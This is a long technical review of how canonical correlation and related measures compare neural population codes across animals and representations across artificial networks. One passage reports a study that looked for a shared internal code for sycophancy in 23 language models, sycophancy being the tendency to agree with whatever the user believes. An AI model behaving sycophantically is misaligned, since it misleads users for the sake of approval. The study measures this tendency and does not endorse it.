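In one monkey's motor cortex, the top four canonical correlations between days averaged 93 per cent of the value for two blocks of trials from the same day. Without alignment, the figure was 38 per cent. A hand-velocity decoder that was trained once and then left unchanged worked almost as well on aligned activity from up to two years later as a decoder trained on that later day. In all three monkeys tested, classifiers that predicted the upcoming target from aligned premotor activity did nearly as well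 on another day as classifiers trained that day. In one example, a classifier was right 73 per cent of the time on its own day and 54 per cent on another day after alignment. A classifier that used the recorded activity directly was right 23 per cent of the time on another day, where chance was 12.5 per cent. Researchers are still developing ways to keep decoders working across days. *Stable Neural Decoding Across Sessions via Task-Conditioned Latent Alignment for Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2026) uses a newer alignment method and shows that it makes one monkey's activity on day 38 more like its activity on day 0.

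Gallego and colleagues worry that CCA might be powerful enough to make unstable dynamics look stable. To test this, they applied a nonlinear transformation to one day's latent dynamics that preserved the clusters for the different targets, and the canonical correlations fell. CCA therefore can't align arbitrary dynamics. But it would also undo a real linear change in the brain's dynamics between two days, and they concede they don't know how likely such a change is or whether it would matter for behaviour. This uncertainty is greater when comparing two animals, because their dynamics might differ by a linear map from the start.

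### From one monkey to another

Safaie and colleagues used the same eight-target task, and some of the same monkeys, to compare different animals. They had twelve sessions from one monkey, six from another and three from a third, for a total of 21. Pairing each session with every session from the other monkeys gives 126 comparisons. They kept ten principal components, so each comparison yields ten canonical correlations, which they summarised by averaging the top four.

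They split a single session's trials into two random subsets, aligned the subsets with each other, and repeated this a thousand times. They used the 99th percentile of the results as an upper bound, a demanding standard because it is close to the best match a monkey achieved with itself. The correlations between monkeys came close to this bound, and the result held when they kept from two to nineteen components.

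The number of comparisons makes the sample look larger than it is.

| Recording | Animals | Session pairs | Pairs of animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey motor cortex, eight targets | 3 | 126 | 3 |
| Monkey motor cortex, planning | 2 | 72 | 1 |
| Monkey motor cortex, random targets | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Mouse motor cortex | 4 | 13 | 6 |
| Mouse striatum | 4 | 13 | 6 |

Of the 126 comparisons, 72 are between the same two monkeys. Repeated sessions show that the match is reliable for those two brains, but a claim about a species depends on the last column.

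They also repeated the main analysis with Procrustes analysis and got largely similar results. This is reassuring because a rotation can't stretch a weak direction to fit a strong one. But they scored the rotated dynamics by correlation so that the result would be comparable with CCA's, and this makes the check a little weaker because correlation ignores how large each dimension is.

To test whether the matched latent dynamics carried information about movement, the researchers trained a recurrent neural network to predict one monkey's hand position from its aligned dynamics, then tested it on another monkey. It did nearly as well as a decoder trained and tested on the same animal, though the shortfall was statistically significant. The score was again a squared correlation, which doesn't penalise predictions for being too large or off-centre. Because the monkeys worked in spaces of different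 sizes, the researchers rescaled the reaches to a common length before applying a stricter score. The aligned dynamics were still informative on that score.

The four mice pulled a joystick that appeared in one of two positions less than a centimetre apart. Their motor cortex activity also matched between animals, but less well than the monkeys' did, and decoders transferred less well between them. The mice also moved less consistently than the monkeys. Across both species, pairs of sessions with more similar movements had better-matched neural dynamics, as the theory predicts. A probe in each mouse also recorded from the dorsolateral striatum, a deep brain structure that is evolutionarily older than the cortex and has no direct connection to the spinal cord. Activity in the striatum matched between mice just as well as activity in the motor cortex did.

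To study planning, Safaie and colleagues compared neural activity from 400 milliseconds before a monkey moved until 50 milliseconds after. The match between monkeys was virtually the same as during the reach, and a classifier trained on one monkey could predict which target the other was about to reach for. Feedback from a moving arm can't explain this, because the arm was still for nearly all of that period.

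### Whether a shared task forces a shared shape

All the monkeys made the same eight reaches, to targets on a circle, in about the same time. Any system that distinguishes the eight reaches and tracks the progress of each might produce eight paths of activity that fan out from a common start, with the paths for neighbouring targets side by side. A match between monkeys that arose this way would reflect the experimenters' choice of targets and would be little evidence about how brains develop.

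In one of several controls, Safaie and colleagues shuffled the targets and replaced the reaches with 450-millisecond windows taken at random from the recording, including the pauses between trials. In another, they generated artificial data with tensor maximum entropy, a method that preserves how activity covaries across neurons, time points and targets and randomizes everything else. Both controls gave clearly lower correlations than the real reaches. The artificial data are the stronger control because they keep some of the tendency for neighbouring targets to evoke similar activity, whereas the random windows keep none of the task's structure.

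The researchers then tested whether the circular layout of the targets could explain the match. They averaged each neuron's activity over each reach, which leaves one point per reach and no time course, and fitted CCA to those points. The points aligned well, as the objection predicts. But when the researchers applied the same maps to the full time-varying activity, the correlations were much lower than in the main analysis. Some drop was bound to occur, because the maps in the main analysis are fitted to maximise the correlations reported there. Even so, the layout of the targets doesn't seem to account for the whole match. The rest of the match is in the time course, and it could also come from the task, because every reach speeds up and slows down within about half a second.

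In the task with reaches to random locations, the targets don't form a circle. Safaie and colleagues sorted these reaches into as many as 29 kinds and found a match between monkeys close to the level within a single monkey. The match held when they used fewer kinds of reach or only about 20 neurons, and it fell when they shuffled the kinds. This is probably their best answer to the objection, but they had selected reaches with nearly the same paths in both animals, and all ten comparisons involve the same session from one monkey.

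Similar hand movements might still produce similar activity in any population of neurons tuned to movement. Gallego and colleagues tested this within single monkeys. They fitted each neuron with a curve that predicts its firing rate from the speed and direction of the hand, then used these curves and the recorded hand movements to simulate the population on two different days. The simulated neurons had realistic tuning but didn't interact. The simulations from the two days aligned to some degree, but significantly less well than the real recordings. Gallego and colleagues accept that more elaborate curves might narrow the gap, but argue that no model of independent neurons can capture the correlations that come from neurons being connected. Safaie and colleagues cite this result in support of their own comparison between animals.

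Their last control shows that similar behaviour doesn't require similar dynamics. They trained recurrent networks of 300 units to produce the monkeys' reaches. Some were trained only to reach accurately, while others were also penalised for resembling a previously trained network. The penalty was a weight α times the sum of the squares of the top four canonical correlations between the two networks. All the networks learned to reach accurately, but their dynamics matched those of the earlier network less closely as α rose from 0 to 0.5. The connections in the penalised networks also changed more during training, and in more varied ways. A match between two monkeys is therefore a finding about their brains, since their similar behaviour did not guarantee it.

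The experiment can also be read as evidence against the theory. The networks started from different random weights, yet their dynamics matched best when no penalty pushed them to differ. So the task and ordinary learning may be enough to make similar dynamics likely, without any shared biology. Safaie and colleagues could reply that the networks had the same architecture and learning rule, which are also shared constraints. Gallego and colleagues describe earlier simulations, by Sussillo and colleagues, in which a network trained to reproduce a monkey's muscle activity had dynamics like the monkey's only when the researchers used regularisation to constrain its solution. Without regularisation, the network reproduced the muscle activity just as accurately, but its dynamics matched the monkey's poorly. Perhaps brains and networks resemble each other when something pushes both towards simple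 solutions, in which case the match wouldn't depend on belonging to one species.

Safaie and colleagues also point out that neural activity matches much better between two monkeys doing the same task than within one monkey doing two related tasks, such as different wrist movements. So CCA can give a low score even within a single brain. But this result doesn't help us choose between the two explanations, since we would expect behaviour to matter more than the individual under either one.

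### Scores on held-out trials

CCA chooses its maps to maximize the correlations, so correlations on the trials used for fitting overstate the match. Safaie and colleagues guarded against this in their decoder tests by splitting one animal's data three ways, using one part for alignment, another to train the decoder and the last to test it across animals, and accuracy hardly changed. They describe no such split for the canonical correlations, which appear to come from the same trials as the maps. The upper bound and the random-window control also came from fitted trials, so overfitting raises all three values and can't easily explain why correlations were higher for real reaches than for the control. The absolute values should still be treated with caution, particularly because canonical correlations can be high by chance in small samples of smooth data.

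Rizzoglio and colleagues did hold out trials. They fitted the principal components and the CCA maps on three quarters of the trials from monkeys making wrist movements, and tested them on the rest. They measured the match with R², which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a match no better than predicting the average, and negative for anything worse. Between monkeys, R² rose from −1.08 before alignment to 0.25 after it. That is low, but the same monkey on two different days reached only 0.34. The scores are low partly because they cover all 13 dimensions, whereas Safaie and colleagues averaged the best four. They also compare individual trials, and there is no reason to expect the quirks of one monkey's trial to appear in another's, even when both make the same movement.

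Decoding accuracy fell much less between individuals than the match in latent activity did. A decoder of muscle activity transferred from one monkey to another with an average R² of 0.53, against 0.55 for the same monkey on another day. Decoding evidently doesn't depend on most of what differs between two brains. The same approach gave an R² of 0.49 from a monkey to the paralysed man, even though alignment had raised the match between their latent activity only to 0.10. The 0.49 is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tried a range of time offsets between his activity and the monkey's and reported the best result. It also measures how well his brain activity predicted the monkey's muscle activity, not his own.

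The transfer from monkey to human complicates the idea that a population code belongs to a species. Rizzoglio and colleagues conclude that the latent representations are consistent even across primate species. If so, either the shared constraints are much older than any one species, or most of them come from the task and the mechanics of the wrist. Comparing pairs within a species with pairs from different species, all doing the same task, would help distinguish these explanations. The figures of 0.25 and 0.10 look like such a comparison, but paralysis, missing feedback and uncertain timing could all have lowered the 0.10 figure.

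### Fitting on some behaviours and decoding others

A more demanding test is to fit the map on one set of behaviours and see whether it works for others. Melbaum, Russo and colleagues (2022), in *Conserved structures of neural activity in sensorimotor cortex of freely moving rats*, did this with six rats that had no set movement to perform. The rats wandered around a box looking for drops of water while electrodes recorded from the sensorimotor cortex on both sides of the brain. Human observers labelled each half-second of video as stepping, turning, drinking, grooming, rearing or resting.

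The researchers reduced the dimensionality of each session's activity with Laplacian eigenmaps, a nonlinear method that keeps moments with similar activity close together. They averaged the activity for each of four of the six behaviours and used Procrustes analysis to align one session's four averages with another's. Then they trained a classifier to distinguish the remaining two behaviours in one rat and tested it on the other. They repeated this for all 15 ways of choosing the four behaviours. Because they fitted each alignment without the two behaviours to be decoded, the fit couldn't have forced the result.

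The effect was real but small, given that guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Of the 1,980 ordered pairs of sessions, which include pairs from the same rat, about 14 per cent exceeded 60 per cent accuracy and 59 pairs exceeded 65 per cent. The sessions with the cleanest recordings averaged 59.7 per cent. Accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the data across neurons or time, and it was generally much lower without alignment. The map was also fitted to only four averages, which is very little data. Once centred, they span only three of the space's four dimensions, so the fit can't determine the sign of the remaining axis.

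Melbaum and colleagues also tested whether the match could come from the cortex's body map alone, since neighbouring patches of cortex control neighbouring body parts in every rat. They compared the distances between the average activity patterns for all six behaviours and found them more alike than expected by chance in 78 per cent of session pairs. The similarity was no longer significant when they shuffled neurons within each patch, which preserves the patch's overall activity, so the coarse layout of the cortex wasn't enough to produce it.

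Two choices limit how far the result extends. The researchers analysed only the 52 of 95 sessions whose activity formed a clear saddle shape when viewed in three dimensions. Choosing sessions for a common shape makes the match between them look more widespread than it is. Replacing the eigenmaps with principal components, the usual first step in the monkey work, also made transfer between sessions significantly worse. If the shared structure in freely moving rats is curved, the linear methods that work for trained reaches may miss much of it.

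In a similar test with their monkeys, Rizzoglio and colleagues trained on the four cardinal directions and tested on the diagonals between them, and the transferred decoder's R² was 0.40. When they trained on four neighbouring directions and tested on the opposite four, it fell to −0.23. The alignment may not be the cause, because a decoder trained directly on the second monkey's activity, without alignment, did even worse (−0.45). But the experiment doesn't show that a map fitted to half of the wrist's movements holds for the other half.

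### Smell and sight

Most of this evidence comes from brain areas that control movement, where similar limbs and muscles might impose similar activity. Smell doesn't have that constraint. *Across-animal odor decoding by probabilistic manifold alignment* (Herrero-Vidal, Rinberg and Savin, 2021) fitted a probabilistic model to recordings from the mouse olfactory bulb, where the brain first processes smell. The model places several animals' responses in one low-dimensional space and infers which odour an animal smelled on a given trial. The neural dynamics were specific to each odour and had a consistent structure across mice, and the model decoded odours better than existing alignment methods. But the animals all received the same set of stimuli, so a version of the shared-task objection still applies.

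*Neural Representational Consistency Emerges from Probabilistic Neural-Behavioral Representation Alignment* (2025) treated it as an open question whether the visual cortex has codes preserved across animals, as the motor cortex does. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) partly answers this by using CKA to measure the similarity between animals, as a reference for judging models of the brain. The similarity was about 0.6 in V1 (the first visual area of the cortex), 0.45 in V4 (an intermediate area) and 0.3 in the inferior temporal cortex (which supports object recognition).

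Recording too few neurons lowers ordinary CKA scores, so the researchers corrected for it. They tested the correction on two separate sets of electrodes in the same region of one animal, where the true score should be 1, and got close to 1. Sparse recording alone is therefore unlikely to explain the decline. The scores suggest that animals share less of the code further along the visual pathway, but they can't be compared with canonical correlations, because CKA gives the strongest directions much more weight.

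### Memory and strategy

Safaie and colleagues expected a weaker match in areas that serve more abstract functions. Two animals can differ in attention or motivation, or solve the same problem in different ways, even when their visible behavior is the same. Lazar, Safaie and Gallego (2025), in *Preservation of neural dynamics across individuals during cognitive tasks*, tested this in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. Each monkey saw a cue, waited through a blank-screen delay, and then chose the target associated with the cue. After alignment with CCA, the match between monkeys was weaker than in earlier work on the motor system, and it was weakest during the delay.

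During the delay, a monkey can remember the cue or hold in mind the target it is about to choose. *Preservation of neural dynamics across individuals during cognitive tasks* found that animals varied in how well the upcoming target could be decoded from their prefrontal activity, and that this was strongly associated with how well their dynamics matched. A companion abstract by the same researchers, *Covert strategies determine the preservation of neural population dynamics across individuals*, classified strategies by how the latent dynamics related to the past cue and the future target over the course of the delay, and found distinct groups. Monkeys with more similar strategies had better-matched dynamics, and target decoders transferred better between them.

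This fits the view that latent dynamics reflect the computation an animal performs. But the researchers inferred the strategies from the same latent dynamics they compared, so some association was to be expected. An independent sign of strategy, such as the kinds of mistakes each monkey makes, would be more convincing.

Each monkey also fidgeted in its own way during the delay, and its fidgets predicted which target it would choose. When Lazar and colleagues removed the parts of the latent dynamics related to movement, the match between monkeys decreased. At least some of the match in a memory task may therefore come from movement.

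Differences in strategy or behaviour are especially likely to mislead methods that align two recordings without paired trials. *Deep probabilistic model synthesis enables unified modeling of whole-brain neural activity* (2026) warns that if one animal spends time in states that the other rarely enters, the fit can match those states to unrelated ones, making the two animals' activity appear to agree.

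Even within the motor cortex, two members of a species can represent the same movements differently. Vargas-Irwin, Hosman and colleagues (2025), in *Gesture encoding in human left precentral gyrus neuronal ensembles*, recorded from two men with paralysed limbs who attempted 48 gestures, 24 with each hand. In one man, the neural activity for a gesture was most like that for the same gesture with the other hand, and which hand he used accounted for about 5 per cent of the variance in the leading components. In the other man, it accounted for about 34 per cent, and activity for the two hands formed separate clusters. Yet classifiers trained separately for each man identified the gestures with similar accuracy (74 and 69 per cent).

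The men had different injuries and slightly different electrode positions, and one described himself as ambidextrous, so the contrast may not reflect how healthy brains vary. The contrast also depends on the measure. Vargas-Irwin and colleagues grouped gestures by the distances between them, and directions with more variance contribute more to those distances. CCA ignores how much variance each direction has, so it could rate the two men's codes as more alike than the distances suggest.

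## The case for counting any linear map as a match between networks

CCA ignores the difference in variance that distinguishes the two men's codes. Whether that is a fault depends on what reads the code, and researchers know exactly how the next layer of an artificial network reads it. The layer computes σ(XW + β), which means it multiplies the response matrix X by a matrix of weights W, adds a constant from β to each sum and applies a nonlinear function σ.

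If we replace X with XA, where A is any invertible matrix, and W with A⁻¹W, the two changes cancel because XAA⁻¹W = XW, and the rest of the network receives the same input as before. Two networks can therefore compute the same function even if their layers look very different. For this reason, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, consider CCA especially suitable for comparing networks.

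This argument shows only that some set of weights could undo the change; the network's existing weights may not. It also assumes that large weights are not penalized. Harvey and colleagues made the same assumption when they derived CCA from the agreement between readouts. A convolutional layer, which applies the same weights at every position in an image, can undo a mixing of channels but not an arbitrary mixing of positions.

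### Models with the same outputs

The argument is stronger at a network's last layer, where a theorem supports it. Many classifiers and language models turn an input x into a final representation f(x) and hold a vector g(y) for each possible answer y. An answer's score is the dot product of f(x) and g(y), and higher scores become higher probabilities. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved that if two such models give every answer the same probability for every input, some invertible linear map turns one model's final representations into the other's.

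For a model with representation f(x) and answer vectors g(a), the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of answers a and b is (g(a) − g(b))ᵀf(x). If two models have the same probabilities, this value must be the same in both for every pair of answers. When the representation has M units, M pairs give M equations, which can be written together as L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x), where the columns of L and L′ are the differences between answer vectors in the two models. If the pairs are chosen so that L′ is invertible, then f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x), so a linear map takes f(x) to f′(x).

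The inversion requires M independent differences, and therefore at least M + 1 possible answers. Language models easily meet this condition. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, chooses among about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than the number of units in its representations. A classifier with ten categories meets the condition only if its final representation has nine units or fewer.

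Where the theorem applies, Procrustes analysis could give a low similarity score to two models that always produce the same outputs. An analyst who wants to treat models with identical behaviour as having the same code therefore has to count any invertible linear map as a match, at least at the last layer.

However, the theorem requires exactly equal probabilities, and nearly equal ones are not enough. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) constructs pairs of models whose outputs grow ever closer while their representations stay far from any linear relation. In one simulation, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001. The construction rearranges which answers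 lie near each other, then lengthens the answer vectors so that the top answer takes nearly all the probability. The arrangement then changes only the tiny probabilities of the other answers, which barely affect the divergence.

Nielsen and colleagues saw a similar rearrangement in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Two networks with a two-unit final representation had nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. One placed trucks between automobiles and ships, and the other between automobiles and horses. Their output probabilities were not close, so the example shows that networks with similar test losses can differ by more than a linear map, but it doesn't show this for networks with nearly the same outputs. Nobody has a comparable theorem for earlier layers, where most comparisons take place.

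### SVCCA

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) introduced CCA as a way to compare deep networks. Two years earlier, Li and colleagues had tried to match individual units. *SVCCA* instead treats a unit as the list of its responses to every input, and a layer as the set of all weighted sums of its units' lists. An invertible linear map of the units leaves that set unchanged.

Their method has three steps:

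1. Apply a singular value decomposition to each layer and keep the strongest directions, enough to explain 99 per cent of the variance.
2. Run CCA on the directions that remain.
3. Average the canonical correlations.

The appendix applies the 99 per cent threshold to the sum of the singular values rather than the sum of their squares, which keeps more directions than the usual definition of variance would.

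An example shows why SVCCA doesn't use CCA alone. Layer A has 50 directions. Layer B has the same 50 plus 150 directions of noise, while layer C has the same 50 plus 150 useful directions that A lacks. CCA finds 50 perfect correlations in both comparisons, although A contains everything useful in B and only part of what is useful in C. If the noise is faint, SVCCA's first step, singular value decomposition, removes it and leaves B with 50 directions. The final score still equals 1 in both cases, because it averages the correlations over the number of directions in the smaller layer. Readers therefore need the number of directions kept as well as the score to tell the two cases apart.

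Raghu and colleagues trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different random weights and ran SVCCA on matching layers. They then kept only the directions in a layer on which the two networks agreed best. Without retraining, 25 directions in a fully connected layer gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512 units. Far more than 25 units were needed to match that accuracy when they were chosen at random or for being the most active. So the networks' accuracy seems to depend mainly on the directions they share under a linear map. This is probably the best experimental support for the broad invariance. Some of the reduction is due to the task, though, since the output of a ten-category classifier depends on at most ten directions in its last hidden layer.

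The useful directions were also spread across units. Keeping even 100 well-chosen units gave lower accuracy than keeping the top 20 directions, so each direction involved at least five units on average. Matching individual units between networks would miss such directions.

Raghu and colleagues compared each layer during training with its final state and found that the layers nearest the input settled first. They therefore tried freezing layers one by one during training, starting from the input. This saved computation and seemed to improve accuracy on new images. They also compared two different architectures and found that the layers near the input were noticeably similar, but that similarity fell towards the output.

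### Projection-weighted CCA

A plain average assumes that all canonical correlations are equally important. Morcos and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing layers at different points in training. Many correlations with the final state were still changing long after accuracy levelled off. Directions that stabilised early stayed stable, while the least stable ones soon lost their correlation with later versions of the layer. The researchers concluded that the unstable directions were noise that was unnecessary to the network.

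Projection-weighted CCA keeps all the directions but weights them unequally. To find the weight of a canonical direction in the first layer, the analyst takes the dot product of its values with each unit's responses across the inputs, then adds up the absolute values of these products. The analyst scales the weights to sum to 1 and uses them to average the correlations, so a direction that accounts for much of the layer's activity counts for more. Because the weights come from the first layer alone, swapping the two layers can change the score.

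In simulated layers of 200 units that mixed shared signals with faint noise, the plain average fell sharply as the share of noise grew. SVCCA did better, and the projection-weighted average hardly changed. But weighting doesn't distinguish networks X and C in the earlier example. Both of their canonical correlations are 1, so any weighted average is also 1.

Morcos and colleagues used the method to compare networks that generalise with networks that memorise. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and five with one fixed set of random labels, which a network can only memorise. All ten reached nearly zero error on the training images. Early layers were equally similar in both groups. In later layers, the generalising networks were much more similar to one another than the memorising networks were, and the memorising networks were no more similar to one another than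 to the generalising ones. Comparing activity without fitting a map did not reveal this difference. Even the generalising networks were some way from a perfect match in their later layers.

Wider networks also converged to more similar codes. Across pairs of networks, the correlation between distance and test accuracy was −0.96, and Morcos and colleagues suggest that similarity measured on training images might predict accuracy on new ones. But wider networks were also more accurate, so the correlation may not hold among networks of the same width.

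They also compared 200 networks with the same architecture but different learning rates. The networks fell into five clusters according to learning rate. Nearly the same clusters had appeared in earlier work that measured how well networks withstand the deletion of their filters. Since that test doesn't involve CCA, the agreement is good evidence that CCA distances reflect something about how networks work.

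### As many units as inputs

Kornblith and colleagues proved in 2019 that ignoring invertible linear maps can make a measure useless. If two layers each have at least as many units as there are inputs, and each layer's responses to those inputs are linearly independent, the measure must give both layers the same score against any third layer.

A weighted sum of units has one adjustable weight per unit. With as many weights as inputs, an analyst can make the sum take any value on every input. Weighted sums of one layer can then reproduce every unit of the other exactly, even if one layer comes from a trained network and the other holds random numbers. Centring the data lowers the number of units needed by one, so with four inputs, three independent units in each network would be enough for every canonical correlation to equal 1.

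Real networks often exceed this threshold. With one row per image, the convolutional layer described earlier has 131,072 columns, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Kornblith and colleagues find it unnatural that comparing two networks should require more examples than training them did.

Their other objection is that scale matters in training. Gradient descent, the usual training method, learns fastest along high-variance directions. The scale of the inputs also affects which solution a network reaches if training stops early or the network has more weights than it needs. Scale is also consistent between networks, since those trained from different random weights develop similar large principal components. CCA, which ignores scale, would give the same score to two networks that match only in their largest components and two that match only in their smallest. This objection is serious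 for questions about how networks learn, but it doesn't weaken the readout argument for a finished network whose later weights already suit its code.

### Finding the same layer in another network

To choose between measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks with the same architecture from different random weights. For each layer in one network, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another. A good measure should pick the layer in the same position. They ran the test on ten-layer image classifiers, leaving out the output layer, and on Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. The Transformer encoders had 12 sublayers and were trained to translate English into German. The researchers read each sublayer at four places, so the last column gives a range.

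| Measure | Image classifiers, % correct | Translation encoders, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |

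Guessing among nine layers would be right about 11 per cent of the time, so most versions of CCA did no better than chance on the image classifiers. A score of 1.4 per cent is far worse than chance, which suggests a systematic error. Canonical correlations tend to rise with the number of units, so CCA probably gave the widest layers the highest scores, whether or not they were the corresponding ones.

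In the translation results, which get much less attention, CCA with squared correlations beat linear CKA at three of the four places. All the sublayers had the same width, and the test used 75,804 tokens, far more than the number of units. Under those conditions, invariance to linear maps did no harm. The failure on image classifiers therefore seems to come mostly from unequal widths and too many units for the number of inputs, rather than from the invariance itself.

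In the translation encoders, attention sublayers, which combine information from different words, scale their units differently from feed-forward sublayers, which process each word separately. CKA showed this pattern in every network, but CCA did not, giving identical scores before and after the scaling step.

### Truncation, regularisation and more inputs

Discarding weak directions before applying CCA may not fix the problem. Kornblith and colleagues ran SVCCA on the image classifiers with a range of thresholds besides 99 per cent, and none of them revealed the order of the layers. Keeping only a few components, as the monkey studies do, means the theorem no longer applies, but it makes the score depend on variance again.

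Regularised CCA adds a penalty on large weights, so that low-variance directions count for less. As the penalty grows, the score moves from CCA towards CKA. Kornblith and colleagues object that having to choose the size of the penalty makes the meaning of "similarity" more ambiguous. Under the readout argument of Harvey and colleagues, that size represents how heavily strong connections are penalised relative to a large output, though nobody knows its value for a brain.

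Using more inputs or fewer columns is a better remedy where possible. Language models produce a row for every token, so large samples are easy to collect. Morcos and colleagues averaged each filter over all positions in the image, which left at most a few hundred columns for tens of thousands of images. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to their results on memorisation, but the averaging also discarded all information about where things were in the image.

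None of these remedies establishes which invariance is right. Nielsen and colleagues call that an open question and present their own measure as one workable choice among several. The right invariance depends on the research question, as does the choice between CCA and CKA. Given enough inputs, CCA is suitable for comparing what a linear readout can extract, but not what another network would learn from the code.

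### CCA on current models

*Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) uses CCA to examine how pictures change the way vision-language models represent words. It compares a word's final-layer representation without a picture to its representation with a blank, random or relevant one. Before applying CCA, it reduces the representations to ten principal components, as Safaie and colleagues did with neural recordings from monkeys.

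Others use the fitted map itself. *SEMASIA* (2026), a large collection of representations from different models, includes CCA among its methods for mapping representations from one model to another. Rizzoglio and colleagues followed a very similar procedure to reuse a decoder on a second monkey.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, used CCA to look for a common code for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. In each of 23 language models from four families, they selected the units that best distinguished sycophantic responses from others and reduced those units' activity to a few dimensions. They then aligned the models in pairs on matched examples. The first canonical correlation averaged 0.94, compared with 0.37 for randomly chosen units. The mean over all dimensions was 0.52, compared with 0.22 for the random units.

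*From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) points out that a large canonical correlation shows agreement between two weighted sums. That is a modest finding here because Wang and colleagues chose every model's units for their ability to signal sycophancy. Each model was therefore bound to have a weighted sum that tracks sycophancy, and comparing against random units doesn't control for that choice. The mean of 0.52 is more informative. It was higher within a family of models (0.63) than between families (0.48).

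Lewis, Gregor and Santos-Villalobos (2026), in *Representation Selection via Cross-Model Agreement using Canonical Correlation Analysis*, used agreement between two models to decide which features to keep. They gave the same images to two pretrained image encoders, whitened both sets of representations and rotated them into their canonical directions. If one encoder had more dimensions than the other, they dropped the extra directions, where the two agreed least. They then trained a linear classifier on the resulting features. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories, for encoders of four sizes.

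| Encoder (dimensions) | Original, % | CCA, all dimensions, % | CCA, reduced, % | PCA, same reduction, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny (192) | 34.2 | 44.7–45.0 | – | – |
| Small (384) | 63.3 | 68.4 | 65.9 (to 192) | 61.9 |
| Base (768) | 68.6 | 74.7 | 73.1 (to 384) | 68.4 |
| Large (1,024) | 79.6 | 81.2 | 80.9 (to 768) | 79.8 |

Two results weaken Lewis and colleagues' explanation that the gains come from structure the two encoders share. The largest gains came when they kept every dimension and so selected nothing. The map is then invertible, so a linear classifier could get exactly the same information from the original representation. The choice of partner encoder also made almost no difference, since the small encoder reached 68.4 per cent whether it was paired with a base encoder, a large one, or another small encoder that had never been tuned for ImageNet.

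Whitening explains the ten-point gap in accuracy better than agreement between the models does. It makes low-variance directions easier for gradient descent to learn from, and it doesn't depend on the partner model, which affects only the rotation that follows. The experiment has no whitening-only control, and Lewis and colleagues describe no whitening for the PCA comparison, so the result can't show that agreement between models picks better features than variance does. It does illustrate the objection of Kornblith and colleagues, since the same training procedure reached accuracies ten points apart on two codes that CCA counts as identical.

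Whitening can also reduce accuracy. On Caltech-101, a smaller set of photographs with very unequal numbers per category, CCA cut one encoder's accuracy from 86.3 to 55.2 per cent, while PCA raised it to 91.6. Lewis and colleagues attribute the drop to the imbalance, because common categories dominate the variance estimates used for whitening. As they made the training set more unequal, accuracy after CCA fell steadily.

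## The case for allowing only rotations

Whitening keeps everything that a linear readout could extract from a code, yet in Lewis and colleagues' experiments it raised accuracy by ten points in one case and cut it by thirty-one in another. Researchers who allow only rotations explain this by saying that whitening produced a different code. On their view, two systems share a code only if the distances and angles between inputs are the same in both, apart from one overall scale. In the worked example, X shares a code with B, which is a rotation of X, but not with C.

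Allowing only rotations requires a reason to ignore rotations, even though they change what every unit responds to, and a reason to preserve distances. Kornblith and colleagues find both in artificial networks. If a network's random starting weights favour no direction, rotating the activations it learns from doesn't change how its training is likely to unfold, but stretching them does. The distances between a network's activations for different inputs are also similar across networks, and some image-generating methods already use these distances to measure how alike two pictures look.

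*Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior* (2025) applies similar reasoning to representational drift, in which neurons' responses keep changing while an animal's behaviour stays the same. If behaviour depends only on how similarly the population responds to different inputs, a rotation can change how every neuron responds without affecting behaviour. This follows from theories that treat neurons as interchangeable, a large assumption about a brain with many cell types.

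### Signal size and noise

Suppose every unit in X and C has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and we use a linear readout to identify which of two inputs produced a single response. With X, the best readout is wrong about 2 per cent of the time for inputs 1 and 2, and about 16 per cent of the time for inputs 3 and 4. With C, these error rates are reversed. CCA gives the two codes a perfect score, so an analyst who relied on it would miss that the two systems make different mistakes.

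The argument depends on where the noise enters. Halving a signal together with its noise does not hurt the readout, which can double its weights to compensate. But noise that enters later harms the smaller signal more. Inputs 1 and 2 are 4 apart in X, with noise of 1. A copy with both numbers halved gives the same 2 per cent error rate. If the next stage adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, the error rate rises to 8 per cent for the original and 19 per cent for the copy. *Robust information propagation through noisy neural circuits* (2016) shows that populations differ in how much information survives a fixed amount of added noise. The difference depends on how a population's own variability is oriented relative to the direction in which the stimulus moves its average response.

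Raw distances therefore reliably indicate what a readout can distinguish only if the noise, meaning the variation between repeated responses to the same input, is equally strong in every direction. In *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (2021), Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Xue-Xin Wei describe a correction that uses a linear map to whiten the noise, making it equally strong in every direction. The map preserves all the information a linear readout can use, and afterwards inputs that lie further apart are easier to tell apart.

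CCA on averaged responses whitens the signal, which is the variation between inputs. If the analyst instead whitens the noise and then runs Procrustes analysis, the score doesn't change under any invertible linear map that acts on signal and noise together, but it still reflects how strong each signal is relative to the noise. For recordings with repeated trials, this seems to meet much of the case for CCA while keeping the information about signal strength that CCA discards. It doesn't help with a standard artificial network, which always responds identically to the same input and so has no noise to whiten.

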